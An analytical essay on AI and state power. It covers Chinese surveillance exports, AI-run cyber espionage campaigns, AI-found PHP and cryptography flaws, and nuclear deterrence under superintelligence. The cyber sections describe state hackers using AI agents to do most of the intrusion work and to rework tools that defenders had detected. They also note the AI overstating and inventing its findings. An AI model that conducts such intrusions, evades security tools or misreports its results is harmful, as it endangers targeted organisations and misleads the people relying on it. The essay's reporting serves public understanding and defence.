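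Police contracts give companies revenue and can also give them data, such as footage of millions of faces, that they could not easily get elsewhere. Street footage is well suited to improving face recognition but probably of little use for teaching a model to write software or do mathematics, so the study is not evidence that surveillance gives China a head start towards superintelligence. Beraja and colleagues also avoid attributing China's political stability mainly to AI.

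### Who buys surveillance AI from China

People who think Chinese leadership in AI would spread authoritarian rule often point to exports of surveillance technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a companion study updated in 2025, Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, and the United States was second, with 215.

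China therefore accounts for about 15% of the deals. Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale* describes Huawei and Hikvision systems in Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, but its claim that Chinese exporters "dwarf" Western ones does not fit these numbers. China's deals do not appear to be large enough to make up the difference. Among the 5% of deals with a known price, the median was $22.5 million for China and $21.5 million for everyone else.

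China specialises in surveillance AI more than other countries do. Compared with them, it was 47 percentage points more likely to sell the technology to a given country than would be expected from its exports of other advanced technologies. Its sales also leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies, while American sales did not. The average autocracy or weak democracy had 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States. The average mature democracy had 1.6 deals with China and 2.4 with the United States.

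Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, they were seven to ten percentage points more likely to buy it that year. Their purchases did not rise before the unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no similar increase during unrest in their purchases of American surveillance AI or of other advanced technologies from China. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when unrest rose.

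The study also found that, among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI when unrest was high saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. Only one of the 21 countries that bought the most became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least.

Beraja and colleagues largely accept that these governments were already becoming more repressive and would have done so without China. They describe the purchases and the decline as probable "joint outcomes" of a move towards political control. Governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, which suggests that AI was one purchase among several. The difference in democratisation is also weak evidence, because with so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

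Buying American technology during unrest was associated with a similar decline in elections, although this estimate is less certain. If China stopped exporting, some governments would probably buy from other suppliers. In the study's data, 36 countries export surveillance AI, and an Israeli company has supplied Brazil's federal police. Of the 23 American companies in the study, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced bans that would limit such sales.

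American companies have also helped equip the Chinese police. Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* found that they had marketed products at Chinese police exhibitions for decades. In some cases the police almost certainly wanted American products because they were better than Chinese ones.

The exports may still do harm. The Chinese results suggest that AI could make an already repressive government better at repression. But nobody has done an equivalent of the weather study in the countries that import the technology, so we do not know how much it helps their governments.

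### Whether AI frees rulers from human enforcers

Dictators have always needed police to make arrests and soldiers to shoot, and a government can fall if enough of them refuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, although other commanders obeyed. Some people fear that AI will remove this check on power, because software does not sympathise with protesters and an armed robot would obey an order to shoot. A ruler with enough such machines could stay in power with the support of very few people.

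AI seems to replace some of the police who watch the streets, and the best evidence for this comes from police hiring. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. At the Beijing conference, a researcher from the Ministry of Public Security suggested going further and using patrol robots that could detect protest banners.

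Software has not replaced the people who use force. An alert achieves little unless an officer acts on it, and the camps in Xinjiang still needed guards. Even online censorship, which involves no physical work, needs human reviewers.

AI could make enforcers more obedient long before it can replace them. An executive from iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, told a conference that its software could monitor police officers for mistakes and misconduct. The same software could search their messages for signs of disloyalty. Officers who want to disobey an order need to know that others will join them, and surveillance makes it dangerous to ask. There is no good public evidence of how widely Chinese police forces use AI to monitor their own officers. A ruler who relied on such software would also come to depend on the engineers who maintain it and could sabotage it.

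## AI in state cyber operations

Some kinds of hacking need a frontier model, unlike police cameras and most of the tools in the PLA's tenders. The best models can find software flaws that the software's makers do not know about, and turn them into working attacks much more often than weaker models can. The American lead of several months therefore probably matters more in cyber operations than in policing or in most current military uses of AI. It is less clear how long the advantage lasts, because a flaw loses most of its value once somebody fixes it.

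### Espionage, pre-positioning and disruption

A state that breaks into a foreign network may want to steal information (espionage), keep a foothold in infrastructure for a future crisis (pre-positioning), or stop something from working (a disruptive attack).

The White House said in December 2024 that Salt Typhoon, an espionage group that American officials link to the Chinese state, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The group took customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

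Volt Typhoon is the main example of pre-positioning. American officials also link this group to China, which denies involvement. American agencies said in February 2024 that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Many of these networks held little worth stealing, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

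The best-known disruptive cyberattack is Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010. It wrecked around 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

American officials have not publicly attributed any part of the Salt Typhoon or Volt Typhoon operations to AI, and Stuxnet predates today's AI. States can carry out such operations without AI, but AI could make them faster and cheaper.

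| Operation | What AI changes most | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Cost and scale: a few people can work on many targets at once and sort what they steal | AI makes up some of its results, so people have to check them |
| Pre-positioning | Unknown flaws: an intruder has more ways in that nobody is watching | The intruder has to stay hidden for years |
| Disruptive attack | Speed: many systems could fail before anyone responds | Every power station or water plant is different, and the victim may retaliate |

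Almost all documented cases of AI use in cyber operations so far are espionage or crime. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Military Times that AI can plan and conduct the PLA's operations against critical information infrastructure, but he was describing a possibility, not a known attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November 2026 that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

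A defender who discovers an intruder often can't tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Someone able to copy a power company's files may also be able to shut the company down. If AI multiplies the number of break-ins, governments will have to make this judgement more often, and they could mistake spying for preparation for war.

### The Chinese campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and spent ten days investigating. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them.

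Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in and which data to take. In an example from Anthropic, the AI worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, and a person then spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one person could supervise around 20 such jobs at a time.

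The real saving in labour was probably smaller, because the hackers had to spend time checking Claude's claims. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and "secrets" that turned out to be public. The campaign shows that AI can do most of the labour of espionage, but not that it does the job better than skilled humans, because we do not know how many of the 30 targets a human team would have broken into.

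There are also reasons to be careful with Anthropic's account. The company named no victims, published no technical traces that others could look for in their own networks, and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. A day after publication, it corrected a claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, saying instead that it had made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic also sells AI and recommends using it for cyber defence. But a company has little to gain from inventing a story in which its own product helped a foreign state break into government agencies, so the outline is probably true.

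### What 2026 has added

The most detailed state case in the cyber operations section of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involves a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole email from at least two makers of drone components, and also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. AI agents did much of the work at every stage. They also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's tools, and altered any that were detected.

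Until now, a defender who learned to recognise a spy's tools could force the spy to spend time and money on new ones. If AI can replace the tools automatically, detecting them hinders the spy much less.

Criminals now work in similar ways. In one case, hackers used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing login credentials belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise AI to do the work, rather than for their technical skill.

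There is less new evidence about the Chinese state. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's 2026 cases include an "exploit foundry", a group run by Chinese undergraduates that produced ways of attacking software. Students are not a state agency, but files leaked from the company I-Soon showed in 2024 that Chinese security agencies buy hacking services from private contractors. The PLA has also asked for DeepSeek at a facility where its personnel practise cyberattacks.

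No second campaign like that of 2025 is known, but one could have gone undetected. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and hackers who run a downloaded Chinese model on their own servers leave no record with any AI company. A Chinese intelligence service has good reason to switch to such a model after being caught once.

Except for one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic found involved its most capable models. States and criminals can evidently run large espionage campaigns with models below the frontier, so the American lead in AI will not prevent China from automating much of its spying. That lead matters more for finding new software flaws.

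### What is known about American operations

The United States has some of the world's strongest cyber forces. The NSA spies on foreign networks, and US Cyber Command, part of the armed forces, can attack them. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, which the country's communications, finance and power systems depend on. Washington has not confirmed this.

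There is no good public account of an American cyber operation run mostly by AI agents. The United States used AI for planning in the Iran war, but that is not evidence about its use of AI in hacking.

The public record is bound to contain more Chinese cyber operations that use AI than American ones, whatever the true numbers are, so it isn't evidence that the United States uses AI less. American companies run the models that foreign hackers abuse, and they publish what they find, but they would be unlikely to publish a report on the NSA. Chinese security companies accuse the NSA of hacking, but they can't see what Americans do with American models.

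### What Mythos Preview gave to those who had it first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners, including the team behind the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security flaws that month as in an average month of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun".

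Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. By the same reasoning, until China has a comparable model, the US government could look for flaws in Chinese systems that their owners have little chance of finding.

Whoever finds a software flaw first can fix it or exploit it, but can rarely do both for long. People in China also use Firefox, so when the browser's makers release a fix, it protects Chinese users as much as American ones. American spies who had been using the flaw would lose that access. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal each flaw it finds or keep it for intelligence work. With an AI that finds hundreds of flaws, the government has to make that choice more often.

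Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, so the first holders of Mythos Preview would have had until November 2026 before a Chinese equivalent appeared. The gap in hacking is probably longer, judging by Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American government tests.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter calling this period the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The signatories expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, within months, but thought AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

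### The weaknesses in cryptography

Some flaws are in the mathematics that software relies on. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

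Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security".

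For now, Washington and at least one ally know more about the cryptographic weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI than Beijing does, unless Chinese researchers have found them too. Chinese researchers may not need long, since the two companies found weaknesses independently within months and it is now public knowledge that there is something to find. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing, on the grounds that a pause would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

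Replacing cryptography takes much longer than updating a browser. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030 and large organisations to finish by 2035. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but some equipment is difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

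Even a complete switch would not protect messages that somebody has already copied. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the NSA believes adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. The NSA was mainly worried about future quantum computers, and the public does not know whether the new weaknesses would make any of this stored data readable. If they would, a state could keep reading old secrets for years after everyone had fixed the problem.

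The replacements may not last either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Mythos Preview had helped researchers weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no live system was affected. On November 30, the company described a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new American standards. Experts say it falls far short of breaking them. The NSA nonetheless wants systems that can change algorithms easily, since they may have to do so more than once.

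### China's rules on reporting flaws

Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also restrict what people may tell foreigners about unpublished flaws. If the ministry passed these reports to China's intelligence services, state hackers could use a flaw before its maker fixed it.

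Ding, writing in ChinAI, accepts that these rules lend some support to Anthropic's claim that the Party would get first access to a Chinese Mythos, but he doubts that they apply very broadly. He quotes a study that found the regulations unclear about who counts as a provider of network products, how closely a researcher must be tied to one, and how serious a flaw must be for the law to apply. According to the study, it was also doubtful that the ministry could handle all the reports the rules seem to require, and Chinese researchers were still contributing to the disclosure of flaws.

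The rules cover flaws and may not oblige a laboratory to hand over a model that finds them. A model like Mythos Preview would also greatly increase the ministry's workload, although AI could help sort the reports. But Beijing would have other ways to get access. It can stop AI researchers from leaving the country, so it could probably persuade a laboratory to share a model.

The United States and China may differ less in practice than in law. Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptography findings to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to publish. The main difference is that American companies are freer to refuse government requests, as they apparently did when the NSA asked them to stop their research.

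### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the world learned of two serious flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker crash a website, read its memory or sometimes take control of its server.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 or earlier | The faulty code enters PHP |
| 2024 | Researchers notice the underlying bugs but do not find a way to exploit them |
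| August 2026 | Researchers at two security companies, Calif and Wiz, separately find the flaws with the help of AI |
| October 17 | Somebody makes the first known attempt to exploit them |
| October 21 | PHP rushes out fixes after details leak |
| October 24 | An attack succeeds for the first time, against decoy servers |

AI made old PHP bugs dangerous. The bugs went unfixed after 2024 because nobody could exploit them, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). A human at Calif still decided where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

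The defenders had a head start of about two months, but the leak shortened it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attack came four days before the fixes. Once the fixes were public, attackers could study them to identify the flaws, and attempts followed within hours.

Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a promotional article about a hosting company with 1,200 servers, shows that even a well-run business can patch some systems later than others. Webglobe updated the supported versions of PHP in about three hours. That evening it updated many older versions with fixes that an outside developer had adapted. Its staff had to write their own fixes for the oldest versions and were still installing them the next day.

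Many website owners were worse off, as nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received official updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The foundation that maintains PHP has one full-time employee. AI can find a flaw in an afternoon, but that does not give people who neglect their servers a reason to update them.

Even so, about three weeks after the fixes, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Webglobe found that most of the thousands of suspicious requests it received came from tools checking whether its servers were vulnerable. The attack was difficult to carry out on real servers because it depended on details of each server that an outsider could not easily learn. The most visible disruption came from owners who took their own sites offline as a precaution, including London's Metropolitan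 Police, some Dutch government services and the Australian agency whose website carried the official advice.

This is encouraging for defenders, but their task would have been harder if a hostile state had found the flaws. Calif reported them to PHP. An intelligence service would have kept them secret and used them against a few valuable targets, and its break-ins might have gone undetected. But it could not have relied on secrecy for long, because three teams found the flaws independently within about five weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

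### How long a cyber lead lasts

A simple calculation helps to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of slow patching. Suppose a state finds a steady number of useful flaws each month and loses a fixed share of its stock as others find and fix them. Its stock will settle at

usable flaws = new flaws per month ÷ share lost per month

In a hypothetical example, a state finds ten new software vulnerabilities a month and loses 5% of its stock each month as defenders patch them. Its stock will level off at 200. If defenders patch faster and the state loses 20% a month, its stock will level off at 50, even though its AI is as good as before. A country can therefore reduce its rival's advantage by patching faster, without matching its rival's AI model.

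AI helps attackers find flaws and defenders remove them, and Ding isn't convinced that attackers gain more. He points out that work with Mythos Preview also showed many of Mozilla's systems to be fairly well protected already. Defenders can examine their own code before releasing it, and a fix is permanent. But most owners of old PHP servers and water plants don't have engineers ready to act on what a model finds, as Mozilla does. AI will therefore probably make well-maintained software safer and leave neglected systems more exposed, at least for several years.

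An advantage based on particular software flaws expires, often within weeks for browsers and within years for old equipment. A state with better AI models can stay ahead in finding flaws for as long as its lead in models lasts, but it has to keep discovering new flaws and will find fewer if both countries' software improves. This makes hacking a weaker route to world domination, and a less reliable way to sabotage a rival's AI project, than some people claim. Stored secrets are the main exception, because later patches can't protect messages that a foreign government has already copied.

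A rival could also steal the model. According to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), the Financial Times reported that security at OpenAI and Anthropic is at or slightly below the third level of a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. That is enough to resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. If Chinese hackers copied an unreleased American model, China would gain its ability to find flaws without first closing the research gap, though it would still need enough chips to run the model at scale.

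## Whether superintelligence would give one state decisive military power

Hacking alone is unlikely to give a state lasting power over its rivals, because defenders eventually fix the flaws that hackers exploit. People who expect superintelligence to bring world domination think it would also produce new weapons, too quickly for anyone else to respond. The argument goes back to Nick Bostrom, and its best-known recent version is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The argument has four premises.

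1. The first state with superintelligence gains a vast automated research workforce.
2. It turns the research into working weapons within a few years.
3. The weapons can defeat every rival, including one with nuclear forces.
4. No rival can copy the technology, or stop the leader, in time.

The conclusion needs all four. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only 24%.

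The answer also depends on what counts as decisive. Bostrom's "complete world domination" is hard to test, so Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers a narrower definition. Under this definition, a state has a decisive advantage if it could keep advancing its own technology while stopping everyone else from surpassing it, and might plausibly be willing to do so. A disease that could kill 99% of humanity would not give a democracy such an advantage, because no democracy would release it.

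### From automated research to weapons

A superintelligent system could be copied as many times as there are chips to run it. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage this could give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition, whose technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

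A simple calculation shows what this assumes. If the rival speeds up as much as the leader once it has the same AI, then

lead in weapons technology = lag in AI × years of progress per year

If AI produced ten years of weapons progress each year, a rival three years behind in AI would be 30 years behind in weapons, as Iraq was. A rival seven months behind in AI, which is the average lag of Chinese models, would be about six years behind in weapons. That is a useful lead, but armies with equipment six years older than their enemy's often fight well. Aschenbrenner would answer that even a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far stronger. This corresponds to the case in Ord's model where the gap between leader and follower keeps growing.

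Ten years of progress per year may also be too much to expect, because weapons need physical tests. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, accepts that even infinitely capable AI would at some point have to wait for people to run experiments. Suppose a new missile takes 20 years to develop, 16 for design and analysis and four for testing. AI that does the design work 100 times faster would shorten the programme to 4.16 years, making it 4.8 times faster overall, and better AI could not bring it below four years. At that rate, a three-year lead in AI would be worth only about 14 years of weapons progress. The leader could run more tests at once, or replace some of them with simulations, but it would first have to build the test ranges and check the simulations against reality.

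Once a weapon works, an army still has to learn to use it. Ding found that armies needed decades to absorb electricity, part of a pattern he saw across more than ten general-purpose technologies. In ChinAI he gives a recent example from OpenAI, where three engineers tried to build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents could work and monitoring the results. Ding argues that if three people at an AI company had to reorganise this much, a whole army will need a long time.

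Aschenbrenner's side can reply that earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, whereas AI that improves itself could also write the new doctrine, plan the training and run the supply chain. One of Ding's readers complained that he barely considers the possibility of rapid self-improvement, and METR's measurements of AI-driven research partly support the complaint. The OpenAI experiment is also weak evidence about superintelligence, since much better AI would presumably leave less to clean up.

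But some of the delay has little to do with intelligence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm leads to thousands of small decisions about factories, budgets and tactics, made by people who want different things and keep information to themselves. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar view from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. He said that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on assimilation, and that an army that cannot absorb AI cannot benefit from it, however much is available.

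Ding's pattern is a good guide to how long a whole army takes to change, but a state might not need to change its whole army. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years and delivered it with an ordinary bomber. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might produce a similar "wonder weapon", able to disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its defences. The second premise is therefore more plausible for a few special weapons, or for new software on existing drones, than for fleets and armies. Whether a few special weapons would be enough for decisive military power is a separate question.

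### Five ways AGI could change the balance of power

Jacob Stokes warns in a study for CNAS that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, which could sometimes be unworkable. He proposes five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects.

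Growth would pay for more weapons and the factories to make them. But wealth buys less security against a nuclear power than it used to. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea, yet, as Fearon observes, its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion.

A state whose AI supplied much of the world's news and advice could influence what foreigners believe. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that this influence would win wars, because even perfect wording would not persuade soldiers to act against their core interests, and people who suspect AI propaganda may become more nationalistic in response.

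The case that superintelligence would let one state dominate depends mostly on new military capabilities. These would have to work against an enemy who adapts and be worth their cost.

The remaining two mechanisms could easily weaken the leader. A state that builds misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) may lose control of its own weapons, and building it first would not prevent this. As for politics, Stokes wants governments to cushion AGI's effects on society to protect social cohesion. A country could become richer and better armed while its citizens fought over lost jobs or its allies began to fear it.

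### The routes to disarming a nuclear power

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, researchers affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment, think the stakes of the competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. They told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if it does, states will keep holding back for fear of retaliation, but if AI undermines it, one state could gain unrivalled power to threaten and dominate the others.

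Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. To remove it, an attacker would have to destroy missiles in their silos, find every submarine and mobile launcher, and shoot down any missiles that are still launched, all within minutes of each other. Strategists have proposed three main ways AI might help.

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are fairly easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that large numbers of radar satellites could look for both, with underwater drones following any submarine the satellites found. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues describe a world in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the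 earlier pace, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every enemy missile in a first strike, because it could intercept the few that were left. Today's defences are far too small for this. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting, according to Pimpale. He thinks AI could make it affordable to put around 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

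**Attacking command.** A government cannot retaliate if its leaders are dead or its orders do not get through. Pimpale thinks AI probably could not hack warning systems outright but might confuse or delay them.

Nuclear second-strike forces have been vulnerable before, even without AI. This gives the idea that superintelligence could bring one state decisive military power more support than people often assume. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that the United States had important and underrated success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War. According to Pimpale, the United States could follow almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, and a secret 1983 study found that, on generous assumptions, it might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos.

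In Pimpale's view, the high cost of missile defence has protected them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a defence will bankrupt whoever builds it. He argues that AI could reverse this by doing most of the engineering, and gives an example in which the interceptor's price falls to $100,000.

That is a hundredfold fall, but the same article predicts that AI will make military hardware only about ten times cheaper. After a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and the attacker would need more than one per missile unless interceptors rarely missed. Pimpale's own figures suggest that even a tenfold saving would be difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall two- or threefold, and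 the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Some parts could become much cheaper. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can sell for over $100,000 when its components cost a few thousand. But a rival with slightly older AI could also build its missiles and decoys more cheaply.

### Why Fearon thinks countermeasures would hold

Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence. He does not think any AI in that range would let a state disarm a competent nuclear power or defend itself completely against one.

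His main reason is that nobody can rehearse a disarming first strike, in which thousands of sensors, missiles and people have to work as intended, all at once, against real targets. AI can learn to run air traffic control from millions of flights, but it has no past disarming strikes to learn from, and its simulations of one depend on assumptions about things the enemy has tried hard to hide.

Intelligence also cannot supply information that does not exist yet. If a submarine captain chooses his course by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict it. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, and that a defender can make it harder by adding decoys.

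The defender could respond to each of the proposed routes. If the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. They could isolate command systems more strictly from outside networks, and send orders using printed tables of random codes. They could counter missile defences with missiles that change course unpredictably, or with weapons other than missiles. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

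Pimpale replies that the leader would always be ahead in this contest, because each new silo would cost the defender more than it would cost the attacker to counter, and better AI would let the attacker adapt faster. This is a good answer where the defender has to design and build something new, but a weaker one where it can use what it already has. In peacetime, most nuclear weapons sit in known places, with only a few submarines at sea. A worried government could send out more submarines and disperse its missile trucks within days, although forces on constant alert are more likely to start a war by accident.

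A broader objection is that people cannot say what superintelligence would be unable to do. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them, and point out that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon accepts that some imaginable powers, such as brainwashing an enemy's generals, would defeat any defence. But he argues that if we assume superintelligence could do anything physics permits, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

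Fearon makes a strong case that AI that is very good at engineering would not give one state decisive military power, but the case is much weaker for AI with almost unlimited abilities, because nobody has evidence either way.

### What success rate would be decisive

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has 600 nuclear warheads. A rival's surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving 30, and the rival's missile defences stop 80% of those. Six warheads still arrive, so the attacker might lose six cities despite having destroyed or intercepted 99% of the enemy's warheads. With today's 44 interceptors, about ten of the 30 would get through, even if there were no decoys.

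If each warhead has the same independent chance of being stopped, then

chance that none arrives = (chance of stopping each one)⁶⁰⁰

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

An attacker would therefore have to stop about 99.99% of the warheads to escape unharmed. The chances are not actually independent, because one submarine carries many warheads. One undetected submarine carrying 60 warheads would leave a tenth of the force intact. For the same average chance of stopping each warhead, this correlation makes complete success somewhat more likely than in the table, but makes failure much worse.

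Some leaders might accept the loss of a city or two, particularly if they were already at war or did not have to answer to voters. A leader willing to let one warhead through on average would need to stop 99.83% of incoming warheads.

But it would be hard to know that the system was this good. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to be that confident that it is below one in 10,000. A state could test interceptors that many times if they were cheap enough, but only against its own imitation of the enemy, and it could never test the whole attack. Its leader would have to rely on the superintelligence's own estimate of success, and would have another reason to hesitate if they were not completely sure that the superintelligence was aligned.

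This uncertainty could itself lead to war. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might strike first, or shorten the time it takes to launch, even if a disarming strike against it were impossible.

### Whether rivals would have time to respond

The other premises have weaknesses, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth. If rivals get the same AI quickly, they can develop countermeasures as fast as the leader develops weapons.

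The best argument that superintelligence would give one state decisive military power is that an intelligence explosion could be very fast. Some early writers imagined AI going from human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks, which would leave everyone else decades behind almost at once. Pimpale thinks that today's methods would take months or years at best, because training runs are long. Several projects could then reach superintelligence at about the same time, with none far ahead of the others.

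Aschenbrenner raised one of the main objections to his own argument in 2024, when he wrote that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or even a finished automated researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion. He wants the laboratories locked down for this reason, and his argument depends on it, but security at OpenAI and Anthropic is reportedly still below the level needed to resist a foreign state.

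Building the weapons also takes time. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need another two to five years before it could disarm a rival. If that rival were seven months behind, it would have equally good AI long before the leader had finished. The leader would need to be several years ahead, or to keep widening its lead. A large advantage in chips might help, since a rival with the same model but far fewer chips could run fewer copies of it.

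The leader would also have to choose between secrecy and scale. It might hide a few special weapons or a plan for a cyberattack, but it could not hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit or the factories and rockets needed to put them there. The rival would see the system going up and could expand its arsenal, or threaten to attack before the system was complete. If the leader announced the system, the rival might conclude that it had lost and give in without a fight, but it would also learn exactly what it had to defeat.

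### Winning battles, coercing governments and dominating the world

A military advantage large enough to win a battle may be too small to coerce a government, and one large enough to coerce a government over a single issue may be too small to dominate the world. Many people in this debate instead treat military advantage as a single quantity, so they assume that anything that helps an army win also brings its government closer to world domination.

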